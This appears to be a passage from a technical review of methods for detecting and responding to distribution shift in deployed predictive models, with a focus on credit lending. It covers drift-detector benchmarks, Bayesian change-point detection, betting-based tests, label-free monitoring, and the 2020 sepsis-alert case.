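Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 datasets and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN, which adjusts the length of its window of recent data, detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but it gave more false alarms. The Drift Detection Method gave few false alarms but was slow. In a preliminary test, the results also depended on the model whose errors the detector was monitoring. Switching from one simple classifier to another cut CUSUM's average delay from 2,858 observations to 841, but it also cut the average time between false alarms from about 91,000 observations to 29,000.

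The two benchmarks rank some detectors differently. Iovine and colleagues found CUSUM among the fastest, but it did poorly for Cerqueira and colleagues, who scored missed changes and false alarms together and tuned each detector on other datasets. Both groups found gradual changes harder to detect than sudden ones. So it seems unwise to choose a detector by its overall rank without testing it on data like one's own.

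### Bayesian change-point detection

A Bayesian can allow for a change without knowing its size or date. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, did this by tracking the run length, which is the time since the last change. At each step the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The learner holds a probability for every possible run length and updates them as follows:

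1. For each run length, forecast the next observation using only the data since that supposed change.
2. When the observation arrives, raise the probability of the run lengths that forecast it well and lower the others.
3. Move a fixed share of the total probability, such as 1/1,000, to a run length of zero, to allow for a new change.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

*Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) explains that the learner's forecast is an average over all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. The forecast therefore uses a lot of data when a long run is probable, and relies mostly on the newest observations after a likely change. A forgetting factor, by contrast, discounts old data at the same rate whether or not the data have recently changed.

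Suppose the series has stayed near 0 for a long time, and the learner believes that after a change the mean could be anywhere within a few units of 0 (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3). If the mean jumps to 1, the learner needs about 19 observations to consider a change as likely as not. The earlier learner, which knew that any jump would be to 1, needed about 14. Unlike that learner, this one would detect a fall to −1 as quickly as a rise to 1.

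Suppose the next reading makes a larger jump, to 4, which could be an outlier. The probability of a change rises from 0.1% to about 30%. If the reading after that is also 4, the probability rises above 99%, but if it is 0, the probability falls to about 1%.

These figures depend on the assumed noise. If the data often contain extreme readings, a learner that assumes normally distributed noise will flag many of them as changes. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) therefore includes outliers in its model.

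### Betting against "nothing has changed"

A lender that runs a separate test for change at the 5% level each month for five years has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that accounts for continual checking.

Their method measures how badly the model predicts each new case, then finds what share of the earlier cases had errors at least as large. If nothing has changed, this share, p, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. After a harmful change, small values become more common. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each p before it appears. A bet on small values multiplies the money by

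1 − (p − 0.5)

If p is 0.1, the gambler's money grows by 40%, and if p is 0.9, it shrinks by 40%. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The chance that the money ever reaches c dollars is then at most 1/c. Raising an alarm at $100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however often the lender checks. If the p values after a change were all close to 0.1, the money would pass $100 after 14 cases.

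An ordinary version of this test also reacts to harmless changes. In an experiment on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people without making the model's prediction intervals less reliable, and the ordinary test still raised an alarm. Their version, which reweights the earlier cases to resemble the new ones, much as importance weighting does, raised none. A second gambler bets only on the inputs. If only the main gambler wins, the likely cause is a concept shift. If both win, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. A recession that changed the applicants and their default rates could also make both gamblers win, so this diagnosis seems less reliable than the alarm.

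Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly the test detected concept shifts, compared with a method that tracks how often the intervals miss the true value.

| Dataset | Delay, betting test | Delay, tracking misses |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

*Average numbers of observations, with at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm.*

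The advantage was much smaller when they allowed about one false alarm every 20,000 observations. The betting test then took 102, 156 and 143 observations, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the other method. They later corrected their general theorem by adding an assumption, but the version in these experiments satisfies it automatically. A lender's main difficulty is that it can't settle any of the bets until it knows the outcomes.

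### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Most lenders would rather have a few true outcomes soon than all of them in two years. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few true labels with many guesses from a second model to estimate a deployed model's error rate. Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 10% on a large unlabelled sample. On a small labelled sample, they imply 11%, but the true rate is 14%. The corrected estimate for the large sample is 10 + (14 − 11) = 13%. Poor guesses make this estimate less precise, but it is still right on average.

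They raise an alarm only when confident that the average error since deployment has risen by more than a tolerated amount. In one test they gradually added noise to photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true error passed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800, and a method without any labels never did. Guesses about the unlabelled images therefore shortened the delay from about 200 steps to about 160. These tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many users would find too high.

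Averaging errors since deployment also makes the method slow to detect a change after a long calm period, for the same reason that old data slowed the fixed-mean learner. If the limit is a rise of 5 points, and a model's error rate rises by 10 points after 1,000 good steps, the average takes another 1,000 steps to reach the limit.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to detect harmful shifts without new labels. They train a classifier with a Bayesian final layer, which lets them draw many plausible versions of the classifier. For each batch of new cases, they measure how often each version disagrees with the classifier's usual predictions and record the highest rate. They raise an alarm if this rate is higher than in 90% of familiar batches.

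Nguyen and colleagues' method detected the harmful shift 99% of the time with 50 tissue images from a new hospital, and 69% of the time with 50 patients in a heart disease dataset, where the rate varied greatly between runs. A test that trains a classifier to tell old patients from new ones detected the same shift 98% of the time. Their method has the advantage of giving few alarms when a shift is harmless, as it did on several years of hospital records in which accuracy hardly fell. But it can detect a harmful shift only if the shift makes the versions disagree. If the same borrowers start to default more often, the versions disagree no more than before.

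### Brazilian credit data in 2020

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measured changes in inputs and outcomes on the same scale. Their method, DetectShift, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, which splits exactly into two parts:

total shift = shift in P(x) + shift in P(y|x)

One way to measure concept shift, a change in P(y|x), is to train two classifiers to tell old cases from new ones. The first uses both inputs and outcomes to estimate the total shift. The second uses only the inputs, and the difference between the two estimates is the concept shift. To check whether this difference could be due to chance, analysts fit one model of P(y|x) to both periods and use it to generate artificial outcomes for the new cases. If the real outcomes give a larger estimate of concept shift than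 almost all of the artificial ones, they conclude that P(y|x) has changed. DISDE instead divides a model's loss of accuracy between the change in inputs and the change in P(y|x).

One application of DetectShift used monthly records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019 to May 2020, supplied by the credit bureau Experian. The five inputs mostly described past payments and debts, and the outcome was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months. The input distribution drifted from the beginning, and the total shift grew with it. From February 2020 the total shift no longer tracked the input shift, so changes in outcomes accounted for more of the total. The February outcomes cover the months when the pandemic reached Brazil.

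Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that relief measures by banks and credit bureaus caused this separation, but they call this speculation and did not test it. The timing fits the American evidence on government support. The analysis was retrospective, though, and someone monitoring the data in February would have had to wait until about May for the outcomes that revealed the change.

Measuring shifts on a shared scale also doesn't show how much harm they do. For the invented lender, only the concept shift made the forecasts wrong, even though its divergence was 0.0076, about 30 times smaller than the covariate shift's 0.22.

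### Explaining a fall in ranking

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes a procedure for lenders whose model has become worse at ranking borrowers. It uses the KS statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and other borrowers. The procedure has four steps, and the analyst stops when one of them explains the fall:

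1. Resample the old and new loans many times to see whether chance could explain the fall. Continue only if the fall is clearly larger than a set limit, such as 20%.
2. Remove products that exist in only one period, and reweight the old loans to match the new mix of products.
3. Reweight the old loans again to match the new borrowers' characteristics, which tests for covariate shift.
4. Treat any large remaining fall as a sign that the model has decayed, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it.

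In one of Wang's simulations, a change in product mix reduced KS from 59.8% to 45.8%. Reweighting the old loans left an unexplained fall of only 1.5%, so the procedure stopped at the second step. In another, the share of high-risk borrowers rose from 35% to 75% and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting by borrowers' characteristics lowered the old KS to 20.7%, which explained the whole fall. When Wang simulated a decayed model, KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but the reweighted old KS was 75.4%, so the mix of borrowers explained none of the fall.

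All of this evidence comes from simulations with a known cause. In the last simulation, a classifier could tell the old and new borrowers apart with an AUC of 0.644, which is puzzling because the two groups supposedly had identical characteristics and the AUC should have been near 0.5. The fourth step also works by elimination, so it will attribute the problem to the model if the weights are poor or the data lack an important variable.

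A larger gap for lenders is that the procedure starts only when ranking gets worse. After the invented lender's concept shift, KS falls from 36.9% to 30.5%. This relative drop of 17% is within the 20% limit, so the analyst would do nothing further even though the forecasts are wrong.

### An alert that hospital staff switched off

People sometimes notice a shift without a formal test. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an automated alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after it raised false alarms. The pandemic had changed which patients were in the hospital.

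The failure was easy to notice because each alarm went to staff who could examine the patient. A lender forecasting a default a year ahead has no such check. The staff also knew that a pandemic had begun, which no detector could have learned from patients' records alone. If the alert had missed cases instead, the failure would have been much harder to notice, because a missed case triggers no alarm for staff to investigate.

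### Choosing a response

An alarm is only evidence that something has changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that recent detectors of harmful shifts include no procedure for responding. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same shift in inputs can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the data pipeline. If half of a lender's applicants suddenly have no recorded income, the right response is probably to repair the data feed and leave the model alone.

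Even with sound data, a passing outlier and a lasting change look the same at first. In the change-point example, a single reading of 4 left a 30% chance that the mean had moved. Ignoring uncertainty about exactly where the new mean would be, these are the results of three possible forecasts for the next reading:

| Forecast | Extra squared error if the change is lasting | Extra squared error if it was an outlier | Average |
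|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the reading) | 16 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 4 (accept the change) | 0 | 16 | 11.2 |
| 1.2 (average the two) | 7.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The compromise has the lowest average error, but it will certainly be wrong about the mean. An honest forecaster would therefore also raise the reported standard deviation from 1 to about 2.1. One more reading would remove most of the doubt about whether the regime has changed.

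Waiting for that reading makes sense when it will arrive soon, as in flu forecasting, and mistakes in the meantime do little harm. A lender that waits a year for defaults will have made another year's loans by then, so it should look for earlier evidence, such as payments missed in the first three months. Forbearance can hide these missed payments, however.

Falling back on a simpler rule works only if the rule doesn't depend on whatever has changed. Hospital staff could return to their own judgement when the sepsis alert failed. A loan-loss model that leaves out unemployment would have been a good fallback in 2020 but a bad one in 2008. Lenders therefore need to test a fallback on several past crises, though the next crisis may still be different.

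**Widening uncertainty** requires the least knowledge of what has changed. A lender can set aside more money, make smaller loans or send more cases to a person for review while it investigates. Banks' manual adjustments in 2020 had a similar purpose, though they mostly raised the allowance for losses and didn't account for the chance that losses would be unexpectedly low. Widening uncertainty is expensive if it lasts, and it can make predictions useless. In Lee's supply-chain experiment, one task's prediction sets grew to include most of the possible answers.

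**Retraining** is the only one of these responses that can correct a concept shift, but it needs enough new outcomes. Suppose the default rate among high-use borrowers has fallen from 10% to 4%. An estimate from 100 new loans has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 2% or 6%. With 1,000 loans, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. Retraining too early can also build a temporary shock into the model, as happened when mortgage models learned from the recorded defaults of 2020.

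Designing an automatic response requires assuming that one kind of change is more likely than the others. Drift-triggered resets in test-time adaptation, for example, rely on the original model still being good.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest a more cautious way to retrain, called shadow deployment. The new model makes forecasts alongside the old one without affecting decisions, and the developer compares both with the outcomes as they arrive. This would protect the lender from a hasty replacement, but the old model would remain in use for at least another year. The lender would still need a wider margin for error during that time.
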